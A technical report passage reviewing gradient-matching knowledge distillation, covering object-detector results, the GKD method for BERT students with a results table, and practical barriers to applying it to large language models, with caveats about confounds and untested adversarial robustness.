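The researchers measured mean average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more of the objects with fewer false detections. A box counted as correct if the area it shared with the true box was at least half the area the two boxes covered together. On KITTI, a dataset of street scenes, a one-stage detector with a ResNet18 backbone improved from 81.9 to 88.1. With a ResNet50 backbone, it improved from 85.1 to 90.0, slightly above its ResNet101 teacher at 89.4.

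On COCO-Traffic, a set of everyday photographs with road-related objects, the ResNet50 student improved from 67.7 to 69.5, but a competing method that selects features by the strength of their activations reached 71.0. The distilled students started with some of the teacher's trained layers and the undistilled baseline apparently did not, which may explain part of the gain over the baseline. Lan and Tian tested the students only on ordinary images, so the results don't show whether gradient weighting makes a detector more robust.

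### Why language models need embedding gradients

Pixel values can change by any small amount, but text can't. A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, each identified by a number in a fixed vocabulary. The numbers are only labels, and there are no tokens between consecutive numbers, so a derivative with respect to the token number has no meaning.

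A language model's first layer replaces each token with a list of numbers called an embedding. The model's output is a differentiable function of these embeddings, so backpropagation can compute how the output would change if an embedding changed slightly. This embedding gradient has one vector for each token.

Two models' embedding gradients are comparable only if each embedding coordinate represents the same thing in both models. Suppose a teacher describes each word by two numbers, and its output has slope 3 in the first and 1 in the second. A student that stores the same two numbers in the opposite order can give the same output for every word, but its gradient is (1, 3) instead of (3, 1). A penalty on the difference between the gradients would then penalize the student even though its outputs match the teacher's.

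Wang, Li and Sun (2022), in *Gradient Knowledge Distillation for Pre-trained Language Models*, avoid this by giving the student a copy of the teacher's embeddings and freezing them during training. Their method, gradient knowledge distillation (GKD), adds this penalty to ordinary distillation:

$$L_{GKD} = \sum_j \left\| \frac{\nabla_{e_j}\, p_S^{max}}{\|\nabla_{e_j}\, p_S^{max}\|_2} - \frac{\nabla_{e_j}\, p_T^{max}}{\|\nabla_{e_j}\, p_T^{max}\|_2} \right\|_2^2$$

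Here e_j is the embedding of token j, and p^max is the highest class probability that each model assigns to the sentence. Both normalized gradients have length 1, so each term equals 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, and the penalty compares only their directions. Because it normalizes each token's gradient separately, it doesn't directly teach the student which words matter most. If the two models assign their highest probabilities to different classes, the penalty compares the gradients of different classes.

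Dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training, interferes with gradient matching. Wang and colleagues show that it changes the student's average gradient wherever the function curves. For example, x² has slope 2 at x = 1, but with a dropout rate of 10% the average slope is 2.22. They therefore switch dropout off when distilling.

### Results on text classification

The teacher was BERT, a 12-layer language model from 2018 that researchers often fine-tune to classify text, and the students had six layers. BERT adds a marker at the start of each sentence, and classifiers use the marker's vector as a summary of the sentence. Besides basic GKD, Wang and colleagues tested an extended version that also matches these summary vectors in the intermediate layers and the gradients with respect to them. BERT-PKD, an earlier method, matches the vectors without the gradients.

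The table shows the average score on four tasks from GLUE, a benchmark of language understanding, where the teacher scores 85.0. It also shows how often the student chose the teacher's label on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences. For both SST-2 and MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, it gives the correlation between the two models' word-importance scores, multiplied by 100.

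| Training | GLUE average | Same label, SST-2 | Word importance, SST-2 | Word importance, MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | 83.1 | 93.7 | 31.2 | 15.8 |
| BERT-PKD | 83.2 | 93.7 | 31.6 | 17.1 |
| GKD | 83.5 | 94.3 | 49.7 | 35.6 |
| Extended GKD | 83.7 | 94.9 | 53.5 | 28.2 |

Students trained with ordinary distillation agreed with the teacher on 93.7% of labels, but their word-importance scores correlated with the teacher's at only 0.31. GKD raised this correlation to 0.50. Some improvement is expected, because the importance scores come from the same kind of gradient that GKD trains. A more independent test would be to delete the words the teacher relies on and check whether the student's answer changes in the same way as the teacher's.

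The gain in accuracy is small and may not come from gradient matching. With dropout switched back on, extended GKD averaged 83.2, the same as BERT-PKD. The comparison doesn't include a BERT-PKD student trained without dropout, so switching dropout off could account for some or all of the difference. Training also took about twice as long as ordinary distillation (7.5 hours instead of 3.7 on MNLI).

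Wang and colleagues didn't test the students on adversarial text, and matched embedding gradients are little evidence of how they would perform on it. An attacker has to replace one token with another, which usually moves the embedding much farther than the small changes a gradient describes. The gradient predicts the effect of such a large change only if the model is nearly linear between the two embeddings. GKD also doesn't constrain the gradient's length, so the student could still react far more strongly than its teacher to a changed word.

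### Large language models

Language model distillation still relies mainly on matching outputs. The usual loss sums the KL divergence between the teacher's and student's probabilities for each successive token (*MTA*, 2026). *MTA* also aligns the models' intermediate features at different depths. *Distillation of Large Language Models via Concrete Score Matching* (2025) likewise aims to match the probabilities for each token. A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no method that matches input or embedding gradients when distilling a large language model.

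"Gradient matching" appears in this literature with another meaning. *A Survey of Slow Thinking-based Reasoning LLMs using Reinforced Learning* (2025) uses it for a way of creating synthetic training data so that the student's gradients on that data resemble the teacher's on real data. Such methods normally use gradients with respect to the weights, not the input.

Applying GKD to a large model would raise practical problems. Computing the teacher's gradients requires access to its weights, and *KDFP* (2026) notes that developers can use only the inputs and outputs of proprietary teachers. The student also needs the teacher's vocabulary and embeddings. When Wang and colleagues applied their method to DistilBERT, a smaller model with its own embeddings, they had to drop the embedding gradients and match only those of the summary vectors.

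The size of the gradients is another obstacle. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens with 4,096 numbers per embedding, the gradient of a single loss has about 4.1 million entries. The full Jacobian for just the next token, with a vocabulary of 100,000, has about 410 billion. A practical method would have to use a single loss or random mixtures of outputs, as in Sobolev training, and would still have to backpropagate twice through the student.

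Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, reviews the two parts of such a method separately. One is a penalty on the size of the embedding gradient, and the other is distillation from a robust teacher, with or without adversarial examples. Maloyan writes in the literature review that a suitably trained student can inherit some of the teacher's robustness, but the thesis's own defence experiments test other methods, such as having several models vote.

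This report does not cover the separate question of whether a distilled language model keeps its teacher's refusals of harmful requests or its resistance to adversarial prompts. Results from image classifiers can't settle this, because the attacks on them keep every pixel close to its original value, while someone attacking a language model can rewrite the entire prompt. Whether a language model has refused also depends on its whole answer. A test would have to give the teacher and student the same harmful requests and also attack each model separately. It should include harmless requests too, because a student that refused everything would otherwise appear perfectly robust.
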